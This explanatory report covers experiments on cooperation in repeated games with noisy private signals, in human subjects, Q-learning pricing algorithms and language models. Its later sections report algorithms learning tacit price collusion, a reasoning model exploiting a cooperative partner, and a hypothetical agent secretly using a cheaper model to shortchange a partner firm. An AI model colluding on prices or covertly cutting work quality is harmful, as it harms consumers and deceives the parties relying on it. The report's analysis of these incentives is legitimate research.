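In a laboratory, experimenters choose the error rate and the continuation probability, and they record every action and signal, including those the players never see, while cartel records contain none of this information. An experiment can't run forever, so experimenters imitate an endless game by ending it at random, which has been the standard procedure since Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan used it in 1978.

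If a game continues with probability 0.9 after each round, it reaches round t with probability 0.9^(t−1), which is also the weight that round would have in an infinite game with δ = 0.9. A subject who wants to maximize expected earnings should therefore play the two games the same way. Subjects don't know which round is the last, so they can never defect knowing that the others will have no chance to retaliate. Before each round, they can expect to play ten more on average, including that one, however many they have already played.

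Aoyagi and colleagues assigned 66 subjects to perfect monitoring, 68 to public monitoring and 72 to private monitoring. The computer paired subjects anonymously and formed new pairs after every game. Each subject played between 9 and 22 games, which lasted 1 to 37 rounds. Long games early in a session can change how people play later ones, so all three treatments used the same sequences of game lengths. The perfect-monitoring treatment also included the random payoffs that noisy signals cause in the other two, so the treatments differed only in the information subjects received during a game. After each game, subjects in every treatment saw everything that both players had done and seen.

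### Cooperation with and without shared information

These are the results for the last four games of each session, when subjects had some experience:

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation over all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Both players chose the same action | 72% | 71% | 66% |

Subjects cooperated about as often under noisy private monitoring as when they could see their partner's actions exactly, and the small difference in the first round isn't statistically significant. They cooperated most under public monitoring. The gap between public and private monitoring is 12 points over all rounds, but it is significant only in the first round. With only four sessions per treatment, the tests could easily miss a real difference.

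Some people cooperate even in a game they play only once, so kindness might explain part of the cooperation under private monitoring. Aoyagi and colleagues used data from earlier experiments to predict first-round cooperation in a one-shot game with the same payoffs. Cooperation under private monitoring exceeded the prediction by 26 per cent in one version of the analysis and 35 per cent in another, so the prospect of future rounds seems to have mattered.

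In rounds after the first, partners under private monitoring also chose the same action about 12 percentage points more often than if they had acted independently. Aoyagi and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this coordination was significantly worse than under public monitoring, but the difference was small.

These subjects still earned much less than the theory allows. Because g and l are equal, a group's average payoff equals its cooperation rate, so they averaged about 0.46. Two players using generous tit-for-tat could have earned 0.955.

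### Reactions to a bad signal

Subjects cooperated at the following rates, depending on what they had done and seen in the previous round:

| Own action and signal received | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, good signal | 94.6% | 92.2% | 92.1% |
| Cooperated, bad signal | 41.4% | 55.3% | 46.9% |
| Defected, good signal | 22.3% | 47.0% | 35.1% |
| Defected, bad signal | 11.4% | 13.5% | 10.5% |

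Under private monitoring, subjects who had been cooperating forgave nearly half of all bad signals. But subjects also tended to repeat their own last action, although in generous tit-for-tat with these payoffs that action should make no difference. After a good signal, they cooperated 92 per cent of the time if they had just cooperated and only 35 per cent if they had just defected.

Aoyagi and colleagues also measured each subject's retaliation intensity. In equilibrium it should be 0.29 under perfect monitoring and 0.37 under public and private monitoring. The averages across subjects were 0.35 under perfect monitoring, 0.25 under public and 0.30 under private, so subjects responded most strongly to the signals that were never wrong. But this order depends on which rounds are included. In the second round alone, retaliation was weakest under perfect monitoring, although those differences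 aren't significant.

An intensity of 0.30 can be enough to deter cheating, because it measures only a bad signal's effect on the next round, and someone who starts defecting tends to continue. Against a partner who behaves exactly like the private column of the table, defecting while the partner is cooperating gains a player 0.357 but loses about 0.87 in later rounds, so the player does best by always cooperating. Real subjects may not resemble this average, which mixes people who nearly always cooperate with people who never do.

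### Estimating strategies from choices

Researchers separate these types with a method that Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011. They list possible strategies and assume that each subject follows one of them, with occasional mistakes.

Suppose a subject cooperates, gets a bad signal, defects, gets a good signal and cooperates again. Tit-for-tat prescribes all three choices. If people follow their strategy 85 per cent of the time, a tit-for-tat player produces this sequence with probability 0.85³, or 0.61. Grim trigger prescribes only the first two choices, so the probability for a grim trigger player is 0.85² × 0.15, or 0.11. Three choices are weak evidence, but subjects make dozens. The method finds the population share of each strategy and the rate of mistakes that together make all the subjects' choices most likely.

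The estimates seem reasonably reliable when the right strategies are on the list. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber checked the method on simulated players, and Dal Bó and Fréchette found that the strategies it ranks as most popular are also the ones subjects choose most often when asked directly for a strategy. However, the method cannot identify a strategy that is not on the list.

Aoyagi and colleagues listed fifteen strategies, none of which randomises. The main ones had these estimated shares:

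| Strategy | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 31% | 19% | 27% |
| Always cooperate | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| Tit-for-tat | 18% | 0% | 8% |
| Grim trigger | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| Tit-for-tat, but waiting for two or three bad signals in a row | 26% | 35% | 12% |
| Grim trigger, but waiting for two or three bad signals in a row | 7% | 3% | 19% |
| Running tally of signals | 0% | 11% | 20% |

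The last three rows contain all the lenient strategies, which together account for 33 per cent of subjects under perfect monitoring, 48 per cent under public and 51 per cent under private. The difference between perfect and private monitoring isn't quite significant, but the share of conditional cooperators who punish a single bad signal at once also fell, from 32 to 15 per cent. Strategies also became more complex. Represented as finite automata, they had an average of 2.2 states under perfect monitoring and 2.6 under private.

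The evidence on forgiveness is weaker. The estimated share of forgiving strategies was 53 per cent under public monitoring and 45 per cent under private monitoring, a difference that could be due to chance. Subjects who had begun to punish were most likely to return to cooperation after a single good signal under perfect monitoring, even though the estimated share of forgiving strategies there was only 46 per cent. The abstract of the 2015 working paper included a claim about forgiveness, but Aoyagi and colleagues dropped it from the published abstract in 2019 and kept the findings on leniency and complexity.

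The most common cooperative strategy under private monitoring was to keep a running tally of signals. The tally starts at zero, rises by one after a good signal and falls by one after a bad signal, within upper and lower limits. The player cooperates as long as the tally isn't negative. The player therefore punishes a bad signal in the first round, but not a bad signal in the second round if the first was good.

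This rule makes sense when many people defect from the start. In theory, simple triggers fail because everyone cooperates in the first round, so a player who sees a bad signal in that round knows it is wrong. In the private treatment, however, 39 per cent of subjects defected in the first round, so a bad signal was correct about 85 per cent of the time.

Suppose, to simplify, that everyone who cooperated in the first round was playing grim trigger and everyone else always defected. After a bad first signal, the chance that your partner cooperates next is 0.133. This is just below 0.134, the threshold for giving up in the belief-based equilibria described earlier, so stopping is marginally better. After a good signal and then a bad one, the chance is 0.33, so it is better to continue cooperating. The tally gives the same answer in both cases. Aoyagi and colleagues note that a population of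 people with different fixed strategies can stand in for a single player who randomises at the start.

### When signals get worse

If ε rises, the equilibrium formula requires stronger retaliation. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, tested this with 224 students at the University of Tokyo. Signals were right 90 per cent of the time for half the students and 70 per cent of the time for the other half. Each student played five games with a continuation probability of 29/30, so games lasted 30 rounds on average. Cooperating also sacrificed less payoff than in the New York experiment, with g and l both 2/9. Generous tit-for-tat could therefore sustain cooperation even at the lower accuracy.

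| | Accuracy 0.9 | Accuracy 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 90.5% | 74.8% |
| Cooperation over all rounds | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56.0% | 43.7% |
| Retaliation intensity, all choices together | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Retaliation intensity, averaged over subjects | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Retaliation intensity needed in equilibrium | 0.24 | 0.47 |

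Sustaining cooperation required twice as much retaliation when signals were poor as when they were accurate, but subjects' retaliation did not rise and may have fallen slightly. They retaliated a little more than necessary when signals were accurate, and only about half to three fifths as much as necessary when signals were poor.

The shortfall gave their partners a reason to defect. At an accuracy of 0.7, cooperating lowered a subject's payoff by 0.22 and raised their expected payoff in the next round by only 0.12 to 0.14, depending on the average used. A subject who always defected would have earned more. At an accuracy of 0.9, the expected gain in the next round was 0.28 to 0.35, so cooperating was worthwhile. Longer punishments could change these results, but strategies that use them made up only an estimated 13 per cent of the total at the lower accuracy. Subjects at that accuracy still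 cooperated in 60 per cent of rounds.

Inexperience doesn't explain the result. With accurate signals, subjects cooperated about 12 percentage points more in the third game than in the first, and then their behaviour stabilised. With poor signals, their behaviour changed little across games, and retaliation did not grow stronger.

### Waiting for a second signal, or forgiving at random

Both experiments found that people often keep cooperating after a bad signal, but the researchers disagree about which strategies people use. Aoyagi and colleagues estimated that lenient players also consider signals before the latest one, for example by waiting for a second bad signal in a row before they stop cooperating. Kayaba and colleagues argue that most lenient players look only at the latest signal and, if it is bad, forgive it with some probability.

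If your partner punishes only after two bad signals in a row, you can defect every second round with little risk. There is no such safe pattern to learn if they forgive at random, because every defection then carries the same risk.

Kayaba and colleagues' list includes 45 strategies that respond only to the last signal, with different probabilities of cooperating after good and bad ones. They describe 62.5 per cent of their subjects as users of generous tit-for-tat at the higher signal accuracy and 78.1 per cent at the lower, but these shares include people who always cooperate, always defect or choose at random regardless of the signal. Without them, the shares are 52.6 and 58.5 per cent. Strategies that wait for more than one bad signal have shares of 37.5 and 21.0 per cent. The difference between the two groups isn't statistically significant at the higher accuracy and is only marginally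 so at the lower.

Most of these random forgivers weren't following the equilibrium either. Only 13 per cent of all subjects had roughly the retaliation intensity it requires when signals were accurate, and only 5 per cent did when signals were poor.

Each team's list lacks the kind of strategy that the other team found. Aoyagi and colleagues included no random strategies, so they would have classified a subject who forgave half of all bad signals as a lenient player who makes mistakes. Under private monitoring, they attribute about 15 per cent of choices to mistakes, a share large enough to include such forgiveness. Kayaba and colleagues did not include the running tally. Someone who keeps a tally punishes some single bad signals and ignores others, depending on what came before, and their method could misclassify this as random forgiveness.

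The two are hard to tell apart because the most useful histories are rare. Kayaba and colleagues estimated strategies from each subject's last three games, about 100 rounds. If your partner always cooperates and signals are 90 per cent accurate, you see about ten bad signals in that time, but only about one case of two in a row. In four games of the New York experiment, you would probably see no such case. Some people may also do both. In Tokyo, the most common single strategy at the higher accuracy, with a share of 15.6 per cent, was to wait for a second bad signal and then forgive half the time.

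Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber reported an earlier experiment in 2012, with errors of execution rather than observation. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, subjects became more lenient and more forgiving when there was noise. Few seemed to forgive at random, but Kayaba and colleagues point out that the list of strategies included only a few that do so. They add that random strategies matter less when both players see the same signals.

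When signals got worse, the share of strategies with a longer memory fell in Tokyo, and Kayaba and colleagues note that it fell somewhat in the 2012 experiment too. Theories of long reviews suggest that people should instead look further back. So whichever explanation of leniency is right, subjects didn't respond to additional noise by collecting more evidence.

### Why people retaliate less when unsure

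Subjects seem to treat retaliation as a response to an offence, so they react less to a signal that is often wrong. They don't seem to use retaliation to set their partner's incentives, which is its purpose in equilibrium.

Matsushima and Toyama found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, Matsushima and Toyama explained it by adding psychological costs of cooperating and of defecting to tit-for-tat. The Tokyo results give an estimate of the size of these costs. At an accuracy of 0.7, defecting would have earned an average of 0.11 more per round, so a dislike of defecting worth that much would leave a subject indifferent between the two actions. At 0.9, cooperating earned 0.06 more, so indifference would require a reluctance to cooperate worth 0.06. At the exchange rate Kayaba and colleagues used, these amounts are about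 four yen and two yen a round. Costs that small are plausible, but they might not affect behaviour when much more money is involved.

In a later experiment by Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, subjects who could see what their partner had intended mostly ignored accidental outcomes, which supports the idea that blame matters. Aoyagi and colleagues similarly suggest that people react more strongly under perfect monitoring because the partner's intention is clear. They add that subjects probably care about reaching a good outcome for both players and prefer simple rules. No model yet combines all these motives.

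### Shared, correlated and reported signals

Public signals raised cooperation only modestly in the New York experiment. *Private Monitoring Revisited* (Xu and Zheng, 2024) compared several sets of payoffs and found that subjects cooperated more with public signals than with private ones only when cooperation was costly relative to its benefit. In those games, subjects also used more lenient and more forgiving strategies when signals were public.

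Players can also learn something by comparing their signals. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested the idea behind Awaya and Krishna's scheme, in which players check whether their signals agree. They made all signals public, as if everyone reported truthfully, so the subjects only had to interpret them. The signals had an error rate of 0.2. In one treatment, both players' signals were identical whenever they had chosen the same action and independent otherwise, so a mismatch proved that exactly one of them had defected. In the control treatment, signals were always independent.

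Many subjects understood this. In the correlated treatment, subjects who had cooperated and then saw a bad signal about their partner cooperated again 71 per cent of the time if the signal about themselves was also bad, but only 33 per cent of the time if it was good. More than half used strategies based on whether the signals matched, and 40 per cent followed a version of grim trigger, defecting permanently after a mismatch.

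Yet cooperation was 78 per cent with correlated signals and 79 per cent with independent ones. Subjects in the control treatment were extremely lenient, and an estimated 76 per cent of them followed a strategy of always cooperating. In the correlated treatment, cheats had no excuse, so their partners punished them and didn't forgive. As a result, cooperation fell by 19 percentage points over the first five rounds, compared with 9 in the control treatment.

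Bao and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they calculated that cooperation with independent signals required a continuation probability of at least 0.81, and theirs was 0.8. But that threshold applies to grim trigger, and generous tit-for-tat would still have been an equilibrium, with a retaliation intensity of 0.93 and a payoff of 0.73. The prospects for cooperation in the control treatment were therefore better than they assumed, although constant cooperation is not an equilibrium strategy there either.

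Subjects in both treatments could chat for two minutes before each game, which may explain some of this leniency. Nearly all used the chat to coordinate, usually by proposing that both cooperate, and they almost never discussed what to do if the signals differed.

In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) combined perfect, public and private monitoring with either no communication, a chat before the first round, or a chat before every round. A single chat raised cooperation under all kinds of monitoring, especially at the start of a game. With noisy signals, however, cooperation then declined quickly and stayed high only if subjects could talk before every round. The additional chats helped much less with perfect monitoring.

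Under private monitoring, many subjects honestly told their partners what signals they had seen. This is consistent with theory, because Dvorak and Fehrler chose payoffs for which honest reporting can be part of an equilibrium, but subjects may simply have preferred to tell the truth. Talking also made subjects more lenient and forgiving.

### Groups of strangers

In all of these experiments, each pair stayed together for the whole game. John Duffy and Jack Ochs (2009) compared fixed pairs with groups of 6 and 14 whose members changed partners every round. As in the contagion models, subjects who changed partners saw exactly what their current partner did but learned nothing about the other pairs. Aoyagi and colleagues report that these subjects could not sustain cooperation even when the group was small enough for contagion strategies to work in theory. Later experiments by Gabriele Camera,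 Marco Casari and others found cooperation among strangers only in very small groups.

Fixed pairs cooperated even though their private signals were wrong a tenth of the time, while strangers who saw their partners' actions perfectly mostly failed to cooperate. A player with a fixed partner can punish that partner after a bad signal and has a reason to keep cooperating after a good one.

In *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games*, Camera and Casari (2017) let members of anonymous groups pay for information about the people they met, or to create a public record of everyone's conduct. The groups used both options, but the added information did not lead them to cooperate more.

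### How well the theory fits

As the theory predicts, people can cooperate when their signals are private and noisy, and better signals allow more cooperation. In Tokyo, subjects averaged about 0.85 with accurate signals and 0.60 with poor ones. Players using the most cooperative generous tit-for-tat equilibrium would have had 0.97 and 0.83.

Equilibrium theory does much worse at predicting how people cooperate. People retaliate less than it predicts when signals are poor, and few use the retaliation intensity that would make their partner indifferent. Many are lenient, whether by waiting before they retaliate, counting bad signals or forgiving at random, but no one has established how common each method is. Defectors did not take over in a New York experiment with private monitoring, although they might have in a population of equilibrium players. About a quarter of the subjects always defected,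 but most of the others kept starting new games by cooperating.

However, evolution would take far longer than the 9 to 22 games in a session. The games were also too short to test much of the later theory, since a review of 1,000 rounds is impossible in a game of ten or thirty. The stakes were small too. In New York, defecting on a cooperator was worth eight points, or six cents at the exchange rate in most sessions, so subjects could be kind or vindictive at little cost.

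The experimenters in New York, Tokyo and Konstanz also told their subjects exactly how often signals were wrong and how likely the game was to continue, which real partners rarely know. In New York, subjects could also check after every game which of their suspicions had been justified. A firm that loses customers has to estimate the error rate from the same sales figures it uses to judge its competitors, and it may never find out whether it punished an innocent rival. The main experiments in Tokyo and Konstanz used students, and managers with years of experience in one market might behave differently.

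## Experiments with learning algorithms and language models

A simple learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour by trial and error, without the information that laboratory subjects have about the payoffs, the error rate and the chance of another round. Economists began testing such algorithms because firms increasingly let software set their prices. In most countries price-fixing is illegal only if firms communicate or consciously adopt collusive rules, so firms might not be breaking the law if their algorithms learned on their own to keep prices high.

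### Pricing algorithms that see only the market price

In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two algorithms in a version of Green and Porter's market. Each chooses its firm's output, between 70 and 105, and the price is d minus total output, where d is 290 or 310 with equal probability. In the one-round equilibrium, each firm produces 100 and earns 10,000 on average. In a perfect cartel, each produces 75 and earns 11,250 on average.

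As in the original model, the algorithms see only the price. The price is 140 if both produce 75 and demand is low, but also if demand is high and one of them has secretly raised its output to 95. Raising output this way would increase that algorithm's expected profit by about 10 per cent.

Both use a method called Q-learning. An algorithm keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from each output after each possible price. After every period it updates one entry:

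new Q = 0.85 × old Q + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × highest Q at the new price).

At first it chooses outputs at random. Random choices then become rarer, and it increasingly picks the output with the highest Q. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs, each until neither strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The table gives the share of the cartel's extra profit that the algorithms ended up earning, including in versions with constant demand or visible outputs:

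| | Constant demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms see both outputs | 84% | 80% |
| Algorithms see only the price | 90% | 76% |

Random demand lowers the share by about 4 percentage points when outputs are visible and 13 when they aren't, so Calvano and colleagues attribute about 9 points of the drop to imperfect monitoring. With larger shocks, the share was 84 per cent when outputs were visible and 72 per cent when only the price was.

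These algorithms remember only the last price, so they can't end a price war after a fixed number of periods, as Green and Porter's firms do. On average, they produce more the lower the last price was. Suppose each adds a quarter of a unit for every unit by which the price was below normal. If the price falls to 20 below normal, both add 5 units, and the next price is 10 below normal. They then add 2.5 units each, the price is 5 below normal, and the price war gradually ends.

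Weak demand sets off a price war just as cheating does. When Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to overproduce for a period, the other retaliated, and both gradually returned to their earlier outputs. Retaliation was milder when demand was high, because the resulting price could also have come from weak demand with no overproduction.

This is public monitoring, since both algorithms observe the same price and respond only to it. The algorithms also take a very long time to learn. In the published version, *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) added the condition that the algorithms have enough time to finish learning. The working paper's graphs of the learning process cover two million periods, or almost four years if firms changed their outputs every minute.

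### Whether the algorithms have learned to punish

Some later work, such as *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), accepts the result as evidence that algorithms can collude despite imperfect monitoring. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute the interpretation of an earlier experiment by the same team, in which algorithms set prices and saw each other's prices exactly.

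They trained 1,024 pairs, and prices again rose about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. They then switched learning off and forced one algorithm to undercut the other for one period. The other almost always cut its price too, and both soon returned to their earlier prices. But the same thing happened in 960 pairs when the first algorithm raised its price, which would not normally call for punishment. In nine out of ten pairs, the two fixed strategies led back to the same prices from every possible starting point, so these pairs would have recovered from any disturbance. Even pairs of randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices 70 per cent of the time.

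A single price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, as the original experiment had suggested. But the best plan against the partner's fixed strategy raised an algorithm's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The algorithms hadn't found these plans because they had stopped experimenting. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain was still 10.4 per cent.

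The algorithms also cooperated only with the partner they had trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched algorithms from different pairs, prices fell to 13 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Against a partner that used grim trigger and started by cooperating, 77 per cent of the algorithms undercut within four periods and set off the permanent punishment.

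They didn't run these tests on the version with random demand. On average, the algorithms in that version produced less after a high price and more after a low one, so the direction of the surprise mattered. But an average over 1,000 pairs could hide individual strategies that are much less orderly. The test with one forced deviation also doesn't show whether a longer deviation would have been profitable. The evidence for high profits is therefore stronger than the evidence that punishment sustains them.

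### Private shocks to payoffs

In *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, Compte (2023) came closer to private monitoring by adding random shocks to payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. In one version both players get the same shock, and in another each gets their own.

Compte's algorithms keep one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting, do not record what happened in the previous round, and never stop experimenting. They can get stuck in mutual defection because cooperating alone gives a poor result. In the running example, if each player normally defects but tries cooperating in 5 per cent of rounds, a player earns −0.29 on average when cooperating and 0.07 when defecting. To escape, both players have to try cooperating at about the same time, and Compte found that private shocks make this harder.

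Compte then let each player add a fixed bonus to the estimate for cooperating. The bonus can lower a player's payoff while cooperation is going well, but it makes long spells of mutual defection rarer and shorter. If the bonus is too large, an ordinary Q-learning partner learns to exploit it. Compte found bonuses that neither player would want to change, and they made cooperation about as high with private shocks as with no shocks. Algorithms may not find the right bonus on their own, so a designer might have to build in some leniency from the start.

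### Language models as players

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can use written instructions to play a repeated game from the first round, so they don't need two million periods of practice. Experiments with them seem to use private signals rarely, if ever.

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) uses a different kind of noise. The experimenters ask models to write an aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategy in words and convert it into a program. The programs play matches of 1,000 rounds, and in some matches each action has a 10 per cent chance of switching to its opposite. These are execution errors, so remedies such as contrition can work.

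Language models can cooperate at high rates when they see exactly what their partner did. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could also send each other messages cooperated 89 to 95 per cent of the time through round 15. They were not told the maximum number of rounds, so their cooperation was compatible with equilibrium. An early version of the paper assumed that they knew the maximum, in which case backward induction predicts constant defection.

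*From Apology to Action* (2026) studies how models repair a relationship after a defection. Two copies of the same model play each other, and before choosing its next action, each sees whether the other has apologised. Apologies would be harder to use with private signals, because a player who cooperated doesn't know whether the partner saw a bad signal and is waiting for an explanation.

### The same game in a different format

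Cooperation rates can depend heavily on how experimenters lay out the instructions. Ye, Cao and colleagues showed this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), using a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with g = 1 and l = 0.5 in this report's notation. The models saw each other's actions without error. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

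Each model received a persona, a short description of the character it should play. The character was always a strategic player who wants to maximise their payoff, but the description was written as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. A second test kept the persona the same and changed the description of the game. One version used the standard labels, one called the actions "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", and one emphasised risk. A third test presented the history of play as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

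In October, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, published fuller results. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points, when two copies of a model played each other:

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
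| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

All the persona effects are statistically significant. The other two effects on Gemini are not, and neither are the effects of the history format on Claude and DeepSeek.

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 per cent of the time when its persona was written as a paragraph and 23 per cent when it was written as a bullet list. A table had an even stronger effect against a partner who always cooperated, with the model earning 2.00 points more per round than it did with the paragraph. Cooperating with such a partner earned 3 points and defecting earned 5, so the model must have defected in virtually every round with the table and cooperated in virtually every round with the paragraph.

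These differences often grow when two models interact. Reformatting GPT-5.2's persona from a paragraph to a bullet list changed its cooperation by 27 points on average against four fixed strategies, and by 75 points against a copy of itself. The effect also grew for Claude and Gemini, but it shrank for DeepSeek.

Retaliation could explain the growth. If each player passes on a share r of any change in the partner's cooperation, a direct change of 27 points eventually grows to 27/(1 − r) points. A retaliation intensity of r = 0.64 would turn 27 points into 75, although this is only a rough calculation for such a short game.

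These effects are far larger than the 12-point gap between public and private monitoring among human subjects in New York. To measure that gap in language models, an experimenter would have to give the two groups different instructions, because players need to know who sees which signal. The change of wording could affect cooperation more than the change in monitoring. The cooperation rate of 89 to 95 per cent in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* might also be very different with another layout. A result from one prompt and one model therefore can't establish how language models behave in general, and Ye and colleagues recommend checking such claims across several formats and model families.

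The history format mattered less. This is encouraging for research on noisy signals, because a model would receive its signals as part of the history. But with only 30 games per condition, the experiment could have missed a substantial effect on Gemini.

### How a model reads a partner's defection

Cooperation rates also don't show what a model believes about its partner. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it acts and is well behind current leading models. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds against fixed strategies and could see only the ten most recent rounds. The experimenters measured, after each sentence of the model's reasoning, which strategy it thought it was facing and which action it favoured.

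The model's beliefs generally settled before its choice of action did. Against a partner who always cooperated, it eventually identified the strategy and exploited it. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. The model might also exploit a very lenient partner, because someone who ignores nearly every bad signal looks much like someone who always cooperates.

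Tit-for-tat was harder to recognise, and the model ended with the wrong answer in almost half of the rounds against it. In 95 per cent of these cases it had reached the right answer earlier in the same round, then abandoned it. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly classified its partner as a constant defector and kept defecting. Tit-for-tat never defects first, so the model had started these conflicts and was treating retaliation as proof of a hostile partner. It also expressed less doubt in later rounds, whether or not it was right, and rarely corrected a wrong answer.

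Its limited memory explains part of this. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat and constant defection look the same in the record, and the only way to tell them apart is to cooperate and see how the partner responds. With the payoffs of the running example and exact observation, cooperating for two rounds loses 0.68 against a constant defector but gains about 8.6 against tit-for-tat if cooperation then continues. The test is worthwhile if there is at least a 7 per cent chance that the partner is playing tit-for-tat.

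Noisy signals could start a conflict like this without anyone defecting. If a model's partner always cooperates and signals are wrong a tenth of the time, 65 per cent of ten-round records contain at least one apparent defection. Das and Dube didn't test such records. Their nearest case was a partner who chose at random, and the model identified this partner correctly only 26 per cent of the time. When unsure, it usually defected, which is the best reply to random play but would be a mistake against a cooperator with a noisy signal.

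### Choosing with a stated probability

To play generous tit-for-tat in the running example, a model would have to cooperate with probability 0.63 after a bad signal. Language models choose their words partly at random, but a setting called temperature changes the probabilities. At temperature T, the software raises each candidate word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

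Suppose a model chooses its action in a single word and gives "cooperate" a probability of 0.63 at temperature 1. At a temperature of 0.3, which Ye and colleagues used, it would cooperate about 85 per cent of the time. Its retaliation intensity would then be only 0.15 instead of the required 0.37, so its partner would do better by always defecting. At temperatures close to zero, the model would almost always cooperate.

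A model that reasons before answering may settle on an action during the reasoning, in which case the randomness comes from the reasoning and is harder to control. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Das and Dube asked models to randomise in stated proportions, so their results don't show how well models can do this. Writing the strategy as a program, as in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, avoids the problem because a program can draw a random number. A model with access to a random-number generator could do the same.

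### A private-signal experiment with models

To learn how models respond to private signals, researchers could repeat the New York experiment with models as players. They would keep its payoffs, error rate and continuation probability, and run it with all three kinds of monitoring. Each treatment would use the same personas and layouts, and only the sentences that explain who sees what would differ. Some models should play copies of themselves and others different models, since copies may coordinate unusually easily.

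To estimate, within about 5 percentage points, how often a model cooperates after a bad signal, researchers need only about 400 bad signals. If most players cooperate, collecting them would take 200 games of ten rounds, or somewhat more because rounds within a game aren't independent.

Experimenters can also show a model any history and ask for its next action as often as they want, which is hard to do with people. The private treatment has only 84 possible histories of one to three rounds, so asking about each one 100 times takes 8,400 questions. This could show whether a model forgives a single bad signal at random or defects only after a second one, which the human data left open. Researchers could also use Das and Dube's method to find out whether the model attributes the first bad signal to an error or to a defection, and what it infers about the signals its partner has received.

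A further treatment should raise the error rate to 0.3, which would roughly double the retaliation intensity that generous tit-for-tat requires. Participants in Tokyo didn't retaliate more strongly when their signals became less accurate. Models trained on human writing might behave the same way, or they might work out the incentives and retaliate more strongly.

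## What the results imply for AI agents that cannot verify each other

Suppose company A's AI agent translates documents for company B, and B's agent cleans sales data for A. In each exchange, each agent does one job for the other company. For each job, an agent can use a large model or secretly save $5 by using a small one. The large model does good work 90 per cent of the time and the small one 52 per cent, and a good job is worth $50 more to the recipient than a poor one. Each agent sees only the quality of the work it receives.

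The figures are invented, but they are enough to apply the theory. Using the large model costs $5 and gives the partner an expected benefit of 0.38 × $50 = $19. If both agents use it, each company is $14 better off than if neither does. In units of $14, the temptation g and the loss l are both 5/14, as in the running example. If each exchange has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, δ is 0.9.

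There are now two error rates. Honest work looks bad 10 per cent of the time, and careless work looks good 52 per cent of the time. Careless work is therefore 4.8 times as likely as honest work to look bad. Translations and sales data have little in common, so the signals are close to conditionally independent, though an outage that degraded both models would correlate them.

Generous tit-for-tat is still provably an equilibrium if the agents meet the theory's assumptions. Substituting 0.38 for 1 − 2ε in its formula gives a retaliation intensity of 0.77, so each agent always uses the large model after a good job and uses it with probability 0.23 after a poor one. The agents earn an average of $12.68 of the possible $14, or 90.6%.

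Better small models would make cooperation harder. If the small model did good work 70 per cent of the time, the large one would add only $10 of value for its $5, so g would rise to 1. Cheating would also be harder to notice, and the required retaliation intensity would be an impossible 2.8. The agents would have to judge many jobs together, although each would gain only $5 per exchange from cooperating.

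### Randomising as instructed

An agent must be able to randomise to forgive a poor job with probability 0.23. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. When the models reasoned without a tool, their choices missed the targets by about 16 to 19 percentage points on average, because they almost always picked the likelier letter. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found the same in older models, which answered "0" nearly every time when asked to answer "1" 49 per cent of the time.

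In the trading case, such an agent would never forgive, because the probability of 0.23 is below one half. It would play ordinary tit-for-tat, and in the long run two of these agents would use the large model in 84 per cent of exchanges instead of 89 per cent. The agent would always forgive in the original running example, where the probability is 0.63.

A random-number tool reduced the average error to between 1 and 3 points, about what chance alone would produce. But when Foster let the models choose their own strategies in a game, some rarely used the tool. Gemma 4 used it in 7 per cent of decisions when one prize was clearly larger than the rest. A company should therefore write the probabilities into the agent's program.

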